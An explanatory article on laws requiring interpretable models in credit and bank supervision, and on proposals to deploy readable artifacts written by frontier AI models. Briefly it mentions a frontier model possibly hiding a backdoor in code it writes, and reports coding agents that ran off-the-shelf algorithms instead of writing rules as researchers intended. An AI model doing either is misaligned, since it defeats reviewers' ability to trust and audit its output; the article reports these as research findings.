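# Laws that require interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and whether they are a precedent for AI deployment

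## What an interpretability mandate can require

An interpretability mandate is a legal rule that requires, or in practice rewards, explanations of decisions or models that people can inspect. Several such rules are older than modern AI. Lenders in the United States must tell people why they were denied credit, insurers in many states file their pricing models with a regulator, and aircraft manufacturers must satisfy certifiers about the software that flies the plane. The European Union has since included explanation requirements in its data protection and AI laws. A "model" here is any procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a decision, whether it is a paper scoring sheet or a large neural network. These laws bear on AI policy because some researchers want powerful AI systems to build small, readable tools that would do the work in their place. A government that wanted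 to require this would need some idea of whether such a rule can work.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A model is interpretable if a person can read its structure and follow it from input to output. For example, a hypothetical lender might score applicants with the table below and refuse anyone with four or more points.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
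| Uses more than 80% of available credit | 2 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | 2 |
| Opened three or more accounts in the past six months | 1 |

Lenders call a table like this a scorecard. An applicant with no missed payments, no new accounts, 85% of her credit in use and an eighteen-month history scores four, and the lender turns her down. She can see why, and that paying off part of her balance would lower her score to two. A reviewer can check every possible case, because four yes-or-no facts allow only sixteen kinds of applicant. The lender refuses nine of them, and the reviewer can tell from the table alone that no applicant will ever be refused for a single fact.

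Suppose the lender replaces the table with gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies two or three tests to the applicant's data and contributes a small number to the total that determines the decision. Every step is easy arithmetic, but the model is now a black box because nobody can hold five hundred trees in mind and say how they jointly affect a person with high balances and a short history. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) applies that term both to functions too complicated for anyone to understand and to functions that their owners keep secret. By that definition, the four-line table would also be a black box if the lender kept it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, may be a real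 example. Its documentation suggests to Rudin that people could follow the model if the company published it.

The refused applicant still wants to know why, so the lender applies a second method to the trees. The lender might fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, or compute Shapley values, which give each input a share of the prediction by averaging its contribution over all combinations of inputs. Either result is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a second method produces it after the black box has made its prediction.

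Such an account can be correct by its own definition and still mislead. Suppose the trees treat missed payments and new accounts as the table does, but add four points when an applicant has both high balances and a short history, and nothing when she has only one of the two. Our applicant's Shapley values, measured against someone with neither, average what each fact adds over the two possible orders. The first fact adds nothing and the second adds four, so each averages two points, the same as in the table. The explanation for our applicant is therefore identical under both models, even though they treat other people differently. An applicant with high balances, a long history and one missed payment scores five on the table but only three on the trees, which would get her the loan.

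Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who gets a letter with such an explanation cannot tell whether hers is accurate. A surrogate may also use different facts from the original model. Criminal history and age correlate with race in the US data that Rudin has studied, so a surrogate that uses race could predict the output of a model that does not. A defendant would then receive a false account of why the model rated him a risk.

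Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the field, and describes a range that runs from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models under one light constraint, such as a prediction that must rise whenever a given input rises. Someone drafting a statute has to pick a point on that range. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's written statement to the US Senate, describes a working example from the strict end called 2HELPS2B, a points table for critically ill patients that an algorithm learned from patient data. Neurologists add points for features of a patient's brain recording, and the total corresponds to a risk of seizure. People disagree about how often such simple models match black boxes in accuracy.

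### What the law can aim at

A mandate can demand reasons for a single decision, documentation of a system, or a limit on the model itself.

A duty to give reasons obliges the lender to tell the refused applicant which factors counted against her. The lender can do this with either version of its model, by reading the factors off the scorecard's lines or by computing Shapley values for the trees. So the duty pushes lenders towards interpretable models only if the reasons must be accurate and someone can check them. Rudin criticises this gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which on her reading requires an explanation without making clear whether it must be complete or faithful to the model.

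A mandate can also require the lender to document where its data came from, which models its staff tried, how they tested them and where they expect errors. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives a good reason to require this. It distinguishes inscrutable models, which people cannot make sense of even with the model in front of them, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are plain but rest on statistical relationships that intuition cannot judge. If a fifth line in the scorecard added two points for applying on a Tuesday, anyone could read the rule, but they could not tell from it whether it reflected a real pattern or a fault in the data, or stood in for something the lender may not lawfully consider. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging this requires an account of how the developers arrived at the model, including the options they did not pursue.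 They find that US credit law and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Documentation does not make five hundred trees any more readable, so a well-documented model can still be a black box.

Of these demands, only a limit on the model itself would rule out the trees regardless of the explanation the lender attached. A regulator might refuse to approve certain kinds of model, or accept a complex one only if the developer shows that a simpler one is inadequate. Rudin has proposed rules along these lines for high-stakes decisions. But how regulators and firms behave under a rule matters as much as its text. If a law requires accurate reasons and nobody can produce them for a boosted ensemble, the duty to give reasons works as a limit on models, whatever the drafters intended.

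Much of that behaviour depends on who inspects the model. An applicant who receives a decision letter sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. A bank examiner or insurance regulator can ask for the whole model and for tests across thousands of cases, if the agency employs people who can understand the results. The timing of inspection also matters. Under prior approval, a regulator must accept a model before anyone uses it, so the developer has to wait while questions remain open. When inspection comes only after use, someone usually has to suffer harm, suspect the model and complain before anyone inspects it. The consequences of failing inspection range from a request for more paperwork, through damages, to a ban on selling the product. A mild requirement enforced by an official who can block a product may well have more effect than a strict one that only a rejected applicant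 can invoke.

### Deploying the artifact instead of the AI

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are black boxes because of their complexity, and no points table can replace everything they do. These laws might be a precedent for a proposal to use frontier models only for design work. A frontier model would write something small, such as a scorecard, a set of rules or a short program, and people would check it. Only this inspectable artifact, a fixed object that a reviewer can read before it is used, would be deployed, and the frontier model would take no part in individual decisions.

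The online essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* argues for this by comparing mathematical proofs with chess moves. A reader can check a proof without trusting the mathematician who found it, but a weak player cannot check whether a chess move is good. If a neural network writes a readable chess program that then picks the moves, however, the player only has to trust the program. The essay also gives a practical example, medical advice. Developers can train a chatbot not to recommend homeopathy and be fairly sure that it won't, but they cannot try every input. With an expert system, a program of explicit rules, they might be able to establish that no input would make it recommend homeopathy, which is the same kind of check as counting the sixteen applicants.

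Readers of the essay objected that interesting tasks are full of edge cases, and that a large set of special rules might be no more robust than a neural network. Some jobs, such as running a company, may have no readable program at all. The essay concedes that this is possible but argues that attempts to interpret neural networks directly would then fail on those jobs too. In the discussion, its author also grants that the frontier model must not insert a backdoor that reviewers cannot find, so the scheme reduces the need to trust the model but does not remove it.

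Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, propose a deployment policy in which a powerful coding model stays inside a laboratory and writes plain code, auditors review the code with the help of other AI systems, and only audited code leaves. They call the plan speculative. They think keeping powerful models in the laboratory would require a multinational agreement, and they describe such restraint as very unstable. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a stricter policy. Deployed code should carry a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and computer hardware should not run code without one. They expect neural networks to help find the algorithms and the proofs, but expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network. They base the policy on drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts that a drug is safe before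 selling it.

Google already runs one artifact of this kind. Its data centres rely on a scheduler named Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines. A poor assignment strands resources: a machine runs out of memory, say, while its processors sit idle. Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how a system of language models wrote and rewrote candidate scoring functions while a simulator of the data centres graded each one. The winner is seven lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

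−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Consider a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are one half and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.1 and 0.8 and the score is about −9. The second machine loses, and the formula makes the reason visible: the job would leave it with 18 free cores and hardly any memory to go with them.

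Engineers tested the function on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then deployed it across the whole fleet. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, reported that it had been in production for more than a year. According to the white paper, Google preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced another neural network, because the code performed better and engineers could interpret, debug and predict it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) later described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure.

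The function also shows that reading a formula may not explain why it works. Between two machines on which the shares balance equally well, it picks the emptier one, while the common "best fit" rule for packing problems picks the fullest container with room. Nothing in the formula explains that choice, and the evidence for it comes from the simulator and from measurements after rollout. Selbst and Barocas would call this nonintuitive. It is also an easy case for safety, because Borg has already established that every machine on the list can run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity without harming anyone. The case is not yet typical, either. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that produce such functions and finds that only AlphaEvolve reports use in production. It also finds that evolved functions can overfit the evaluator that grades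 them.

The evidence on decisions about people, which are closer to what the laws govern, comes from experiments. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write decision logic once, and ordinary code then applies it to every case. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) build a model one rule at a time. A coding model is given up to 100 labelled records and writes a single if-then rule. A surrounding program scores the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and gives more weight to the records that the rules so far get wrong. The finished models have a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the set-up. One rule predicts an income above $50,000 for a married person aged 30 or over who has at least a bachelor's degree and works at least 40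 hours a week. A reviewer can immediately see that the rule uses marital status and ask whether the law allows that.

The reviewer cannot see where the rule came from. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents. The researchers wanted the agents to write their own rules, but some ran existing learning algorithms instead, and their output still had the right form. When the researchers prohibited this, the strongest agent's error rate rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. They also warn that benchmark accuracy and readable rules do not make a model fit for decisions about individuals.

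### The sense of "precedent"

Here, a precedent means evidence that legislators can write a rule of this kind, that authorities can enforce it, and that firms can comply with it and stay in business. This is looser than the legal sense, since no credit or aviation rule binds a government deciding what to do about frontier models in the way an earlier ruling binds a later court. A law may provide evidence for only some of these three claims. If lenders satisfy a duty to give reasons by attaching Shapley values to the model they would have built anyway, the duty is workable, but its success is weak evidence that a government could make them build a different model.

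## US credit law: giving reasons for a refusal

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, to make lenders explain their refusals. Lawmakers quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) hoped that lenders who expected to explain a refusal would be less inclined to discriminate, and that rejected applicants would learn what was wrong with their credit. Neither hope depended on the kind of model a lender used. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes that US law has still not generally set a threshold for how transparent a lending model must be. Some lenders have still designed their models around the duty to give reasons, while others have met it by adding an explanation tool to a black box.

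### What the lender must disclose

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, applies when a lender takes adverse action. Adverse action means refusing credit on the terms requested, refusing to raise a limit when the customer asks, closing an account or worsening its terms. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she may ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives the details in an official commentary. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a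 loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have expected more. The passage that Collazo quotes includes a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons, and an applicant given either one would know what the problem was. Lenders must, however, disclose factors whose relevance is obscure. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for a low score, the notice has to list "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

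The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty for decisions that draw on credit reports. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. According to the Federal Reserve, the notice must also name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The CFPB does not accept the FCRA factors, which explain the score, in place of the ECOA reasons for the refusal, so a refused applicant may receive two lists.

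### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a lender grants credit to anyone who scores at least 100 on a five-factor scorecard. An applicant scores 86, and the lender has to decide which factors to name as reasons for the refusal. The commentary gives two example methods, which measure how far the applicant fell below the average on each factor, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research organisation developed in discussions with banks, reports that some lenders instead compare the applicant with the highest possible score, because that benchmark does not shift when the lender changes its pass mark.

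The table shows the applicant's points and, in brackets, how far she falls short of each benchmark.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 32 (2) | 40 (10) | 50 (20) |
| Share of credit in use | 14 | 20 (6) | 22 (8) | 30 (16) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 17 (7) | 16 (6) | 35 (25) |
| New accounts | 18 | 17 (−1) | 18 (0) | 20 (2) |
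| Types of credit | 14 | 15 (1) | 17 (3) | 20 (6) |
| Total | 86 | 101 (15) | 113 (27) | 155 (69) |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares her with people who just passed, the letter lists length of credit history and share of credit in use. Comparing her with the average applicant gives payment history and share of credit in use, and comparing her with the highest possible score gives length of credit history and payment history. The applicant and the model are the same in each case, and every reason is true. The comparison with people who just passed shows where she fell short of approval, while the comparison with the average applicant shows where her record is unusually weak.

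The disagreement is fairly harmless here, because a lender that gave four reasons would name the same four factors under every benchmark, though in a different order. Anyone with the table can also check the letter against it.

### When inputs interact

Both methods in the commentary require the applicant to have a score for each factor. Many machine learning models do not produce such scores, because the effect of one input depends on another. In FinRegLab's example, a missed payment may be a much weaker warning on a card the borrower rarely uses than on one she uses all the time.

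Consider a model with two inputs that estimates the following risks of default.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Low balances | 4% | 5% |
| High balances | 6% | 15% |

Our applicant has high balances and a short history, so the model estimates her risk at 15%. High balances add 2 percentage points for someone with a long history and 10 for someone with a short one. The lender therefore has no single figure for the effect of high balances to compare with an average. It could report the combination as one reason, but with hundreds of inputs there are soon too many possible combinations to manage.

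Shapley values get round this by averaging. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of some reference group. The last bracket is thus the change that input i makes once the inputs in S are in place, and the fraction before it is the weight of that change in the average. With two inputs, both weights are one half. If the reference group consists of people with low balances and long histories, the applicant's values are

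high balances: ½ × (6 − 4) + ½ × (15 − 5) = 6,

short history: ½ × (5 − 4) + ½ × (15 − 6) = 5.

They add up to 11, the gap between her 15% and the reference group's 4%. This makes the method attractive for reason codes, because it divides up the whole gap and the lender can rank the shares.

But the ranking depends on the reference group. Suppose the lender compares her with people who have low balances but histories as short as hers. Their risk is 5%, so high balances now account for all 10 percentage points of the difference. Short history accounts for none, and the letter no longer lists it. Lenders had to choose a reference group for scorecards too, but that choice could not change how many points the scorecard gave for each factor.

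The values also don't predict how her risk would change if she changed one factor. Paying off her balances would cut her risk by 10 points, to 5%, although the values attribute only 6 points to them. A longer history would cut it by 9 points, to 6%. If the lender accepts anyone below 8%, either change alone would get her the loan, but she couldn't tell this from a letter that lists both factors.

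It is unclear how the commentary applies to methods such as Shapley values. A lender can hardly show that they give results similar to a benchmark method's if that method gives no result for the lender's model. The CFPB acknowledged in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, that the example methods date from 1982 and that their application to AI models may be uncertain.

### How lenders complied

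For decades, lenders usually used logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a probability of default. The reasons for a refusal come almost directly from the weights. To keep the weights meaningful, developers avoided closely correlated inputs, even when the extra inputs would have improved predictions. They handled some interactions between inputs by building separate scorecards, usually fewer than a dozen, for different groups of applicants. Blattner and colleagues write that many lenders hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that gave up much of its value, because they were unsure whether they could understand the models well enough to trust them and comply with the rules.

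Some lenders that adopted machine learning restricted what the model could learn. They kept the decision trees shallow, limited how many inputs could combine, or imposed monotonicity, a rule that the predicted risk may only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases. Monotonicity makes refusal letters easier to word. FinRegLab describes models in which both very low and very high use of credit signal risk, with the safest borrowers in between. The reason "credit usage too high" would be wrong for applicants refused because their usage was very low. To meet the duty to give reasons, a lender can change the model, either by forcing the relationship to run in one direction, which loses some accuracy, or by adding another variable that captures the opposite effect, so that each applicant gets the right wording.

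Other lenders kept the black-box model and took their reasons from a surrogate, a linear regression fitted to its outputs. FinRegLab, which calls these proxy models, reports that practitioners now widely recognise them as too inaccurate, and advises lenders not to use them for notices. In the two-input example above, a linear proxy fitted to equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant would add 6 points for high balances in every case, although the real model adds only 2 for someone with a long history. The proxy would put her risk at 8% instead of 6%, and any reasons taken from it would overstate the effect of her balances threefold. Shapley values avoid this particular error because the lender computes them separately for each applicant. Hers would be 2 points for balances and 0 for history.

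Lenders increasingly use tools of this kind. Calculating the formula exactly is infeasible for a large model. One model that Blattner and colleagues tested had 652 inputs, which have 2⁶⁵² combinations, a number with 197 digits. Lenders therefore use estimates or methods designed for a particular type of model. For boosted trees, many use a variant called the Interventional Tree Explainer, and for neural networks they tend to use a related method, Integrated Gradients. Many lenders use applicants they approved as the reference group.

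Turning the output into a letter still takes a good deal of human judgement. In FinRegLab's worked example, the four inputs with the largest Shapley values are all counts of missed card payments, on bank cards or store cards, over 30 or 90 days. A letter that listed these four would give the applicant the same reason four times. So the lender groups related inputs and adds up their values, getting 0.7 for missed card payments, 0.2 for credit utilisation, and 0.1 each for unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. If the lender had grouped utilisation with unsecured balances, the letter could have included another factor. FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can obscure how the model works.

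Lenders can test the result by replacing the applicant's missed payments with the payment record of a randomly chosen good applicant and running the model again. Her score should improve, and missed payments should rank lower among the reasons. Lenders can do the same with factors left out of the letter to see whether changing any of those would have helped her more. FinRegLab concedes that this test doesn't provide a perfect ground truth, because the same risk can show up in several inputs at once.

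The duty to give reasons has not forced lenders to use interpretable models. According to FinRegLab, most combine limits on the model with post-hoc tools, in very different proportions. Banks have kept to two other limits that come closer to deploying an inspectable artifact. First, their lending models are locked (FinRegLab calls them "static"), so they change only when developers release a new version, which staff can examine before it goes into use. Second, banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting, because they are concerned that they could not manage its risks effectively.

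The notice rules only partly explain why banks use smaller models. ECOA applies to both banks and other lenders, yet FinRegLab finds that nonbank lenders may be more likely to use models with thousands of inputs, while banks prefer fewer. If the duty to give reasons kept models small, it should have had the same effect on both. Banks also worry about models that fit the quirks of their training data, and their supervisors expect them to justify complexity. Those pressures probably explain more of the difference.

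### A test of the explanation tools

A letter based on a post-hoc explanation can only be as accurate as the tool that produced the explanation. Blattner and colleagues, a team from FinRegLab and Stanford, tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies. Their data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models were meant to predict who would default within two years.

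The researchers built four of the models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while a larger neural network and a gradient boosting model used all 652. Companies supplied six more, mostly complex ones. The boosted model ranked applicants better than the logistic regression, scoring 0.871 against 0.820 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so lenders have a reason to want the explanations to work.

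For each rejected applicant, a tool identified the inputs that had counted against her, and the researchers checked the results in two ways. They looked at whether other applicants with similar values on those inputs were also likely to be rejected, as they should have been if the tool was right. They also changed the identified inputs in her favour and measured whether her predicted risk fell more than when they changed inputs chosen at random, or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones.

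Some tools passed both checks, even on the complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs or even the random ones. A lender that relied on one of those could have sent out letters with specific reasons that were no more informative about its model than a random draw. The poor tools also did badly on the simple models, though the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on the complex ones. The good tools mostly agreed once the researchers allowed for correlated inputs and grouped related ones. For example, a simple model might have a single input for late mortgage payments, while a complex one might have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two good tools could pick different ones.

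This is decent evidence that accurate reasons are possible for a black box, and equally good evidence that buying an explanation tool does not guarantee them. The study anonymised the companies' results, so lenders cannot use it to avoid the bad tools. Its measure of success was also relative. The inputs a tool picked could beat random and correlated ones without being those that mattered most, and the researchers say they cannot confirm that the tools found the most important inputs. They also could not turn the tools' output into the kind of reasons applicants receive, because the credit bureau insisted on hiding the names of some inputs.

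### What an applicant learns from the letter

Selbst and Barocas argue that even if the tool is good and the letter is accurate, the letter may tell the applicant very little, because the law requires the lender to disclose the facts relevant to the decision but not the rules it applied to them. "Age of automobile" is an accurate reason, but, as with the rule about applying on a Tuesday, she can't tell from it whether the lender should use it.

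One reply is that the notices have more modest purposes, and the facts may be enough for those. An applicant who reads "recent bankruptcies" but has never been bankrupt knows that her file contains an error, and she can dispute it without an explanation of the model. FinRegLab makes a similar point about factors that nobody can change quickly. A real bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, but an applicant who is told about it can still check her record and understand her position.

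Lenders may tell applicants more than the law requires. Some replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit", or specify whether a poor debt-to-income ratio is mainly due to the debt or the income. But more detail is not always more helpful. FinRegLab points out that a letter citing "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" might lead an applicant to put her mortgage first and neglect other debts, even though falling behind on those would damage her score about as much. Some lenders therefore choose the vaguer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

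Notices that explain a refusal are more useful for correcting errors and helping applicants improve their credit than for discouraging discrimination, the purpose that Congress put first. An applicant who sees only her own notice cannot tell whether the factors in it weigh more heavily on one racial group than another. FinRegLab suggests that notices can help regulators and public interest groups decide where to investigate. This is plausible, but those groups would need many notices and some information about the people who received them.

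FinRegLab reports that it appears to be relatively rare for lenders to test whether customers understand the notices. It also says that the sample reasons in Regulation B are decades old, few in number and very general, which can lead to confusion and complaints. Some lenders have asked the CFPB for a longer list, while others fear that a standard list would discourage them from using new kinds of data. According to Collazo, some teams at an online event that the CFPB held in 2020 to redesign the notices proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances next time, which Regulation B does not require.

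### Enforcement and the 2026 rule

The CFPB's public position on black-box models has changed several times, while the duty to give reasons has stayed the same. In its 2020 post, the agency was encouraging about AI. It had already issued a no-action letter, a form of regulatory reassurance, to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning in credit decisions. It said lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor mattered, and presented this as flexibility that could suit AI models. But it listed the accuracy of explanation methods among the open questions.

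Two years later, the CFPB warned in Circular 2022-03 that a lender could not excuse a failure to give accurate reasons by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. It later noted at the top of the 2020 post that the post was incomplete and that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. On that reading, the duty rules out models that nobody can explain accurately, but a lender could keep using its model if it had a good Shapley tool to explain it.

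In CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), a lawyer for a credit union trade association said that the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B and that few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms. The first claim seems right, since the commentary already required lenders to describe accurately the factors they had used.

Circular 2023-03 dealt with Regulation B's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender with an unusual model might tick whichever reason came closest, but the CFPB (2023) said that ticking boxes was not enough if the result did not accurately tell people why the lender had acted. Neither circular had the force of a regulation. According to a notice printed with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, such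 circulars instruct the agency's own staff and impose no legal requirements on anyone outside it.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary remained in force, so a lender that uses a black-box model must still give applicants accurate reasons. The withdrawal did remove a clear public statement that the agency would not accept opacity as an excuse. The archived 2020 post still refers readers to the 2022 circular.

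In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove all references to disparate impact, with effect from 21 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Lenders had long faced liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender could reasonably have met the same business need in a less harmful way. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, and that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree. The rule leaves state laws on disparate impact and the federal Fair Housing Act unchanged.

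The main changes that Greenberg Traurig describes do not affect the adverse action notices, but they weaken a separate incentive to inspect the whole model. To guard against disparate impact claims, a lender had to test its model across many applicants and, if it found a disparity, look for a less harmful alternative. Blattner and colleagues found that explanations were of limited use for this. When they followed companies' advice and dropped the few inputs that contributed most to a disparity, the models became significantly less accurate and not much fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better, but a lender would not have needed one to write its adverse action notices.

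Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two businesses, BLDS and SolasAI, have sued the CFPB and its acting director to challenge the rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The businesses have a commercial stake in the outcome because BLDS advises companies on algorithmic fairness and SolasAI, whose software was among the tools in the 2023 study, helps lenders find and reduce discrimination in their models.

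## Bank supervision: approving the model itself

Bank supervisors have reason to inspect a whole lending model because, if it underestimates defaults, the bank lends too cheaply and holds too little capital to cover its losses, and depositors or taxpayers may have to pay. US supervisors have mostly relied on guidance about how banks should check their own models. In the euro area, a bank needs permission to use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. Comparing the two approaches offers some evidence on whether guidance alone changes the models banks build, or whether supervisors need the power to reject them.

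### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. Banks usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

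SR 11-7 asked banks to check that each model was conceptually sound. Staff had to examine the evidence for the chosen method, variables and assumptions, and compare them with alternatives. For a scorecard that adds two points for a short credit history, they would ask why it adds two points rather than one, which borrowers the data came from and what else the developers had tried. The answers would be close to the account of a model's development that Selbst and Barocas recommend. Staff can ask the same questions about a model made of five hundred boosted trees, but they cannot review the trees one by one, so they have to answer mostly by testing the model.

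The agencies also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who were objective, understood the model and could get it changed. They said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, one who has never worked with gradient boosting may lack the competence, and one whom the head of lending can ignore has no influence. A bank could meet these requirements with a black-box model if it paid for reviewers who were able to criticise it.

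The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps both ideas and still treats complexity as a source of risk. But it accepts that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. A bank could therefore support a boosted model with Shapley values and a comparison with a regression, even if nobody at the bank could follow the model itself.

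The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, a position they had already adopted in general rules in 2021. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

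SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The word "complex" was not in the 2011 definition. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and also deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. A bank's rule that it never lends to anyone under 18 would clearly be exempt. A four-line scorecard is harder to classify. If developers estimated its points by regression, it has a statistical basis even if it is easy to read, so to exempt it, the bank would have to argue that it is not complex. Even if the scorecard is a model, the agencies expect less testing of simpler models.

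The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies leave banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems, and the OCC says the agencies plan to request information about how banks use them. The guidance could therefore cover a scorecard but not the frontier model that wrote it, and a rule about frontier models would have to close that gap.

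### Permission to use a capital model

Banks in the EU must fund part of their lending with capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses. The minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets, before additional buffers. Under the standardised approach, the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets the risk weights. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula in the regulation converts this and other estimates into a risk weight.

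Suppose a bank has €100 million of mortgages and expects to lose 20% of the amount owed whenever a borrower defaults. If its model puts the annual probability of default at 2%, the formula gives a risk weight of about 39%, and the bank needs at least €3.1 million of capital. If a new model puts the probability at 1%, the risk weight falls to about 25% and the minimum capital falls to €2.0 million. A bank can therefore lower its capital requirement by using a model that underestimates defaults, which gives the supervisor good reason to inspect the model before the bank uses it.

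The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB (2025) reported that in June 2024 these banks used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted exposures for credit risk.

The regulation itself sets requirements that are hard for a black box to meet. The bank's documentation must enable an outsider to understand how the model assigns borrowers to risk grades and to reproduce the results. Staff must combine the model with human judgement, and its estimates must be "plausible and intuitive". This last requirement applies to nonintuitive models as well as inscrutable ones. A US lender does not have to explain why "age of automobile" counted against an applicant, but the ECB would expect a bank using the same factor in a capital model to have an economic rationale for it.

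### What the ECB expects of machine learning

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The section covers models with many parameters, highly nonlinear relationships and limited explainability. It excludes generalized linear models such as logistic regression, so a bank that uses only these avoids the extra expectations. For the June 2026 edition, the ECB (2026) lists only one change, the removal of material on credit conversion factors, which banks use to estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw.

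The ECB expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity. A bank should weigh the complexity of its model against the gain in performance and any other benefits, such as faster decisions. Validation staff independent of the developers should check whether the complexity is justified. The more inputs a model has, the more justification the bank needs. The ECB gives no figure for how much extra accuracy is enough, so a bank whose boosted trees beat a regression by as much as those in the FinRegLab and Stanford study could not tell from the guide whether the trees would be acceptable.

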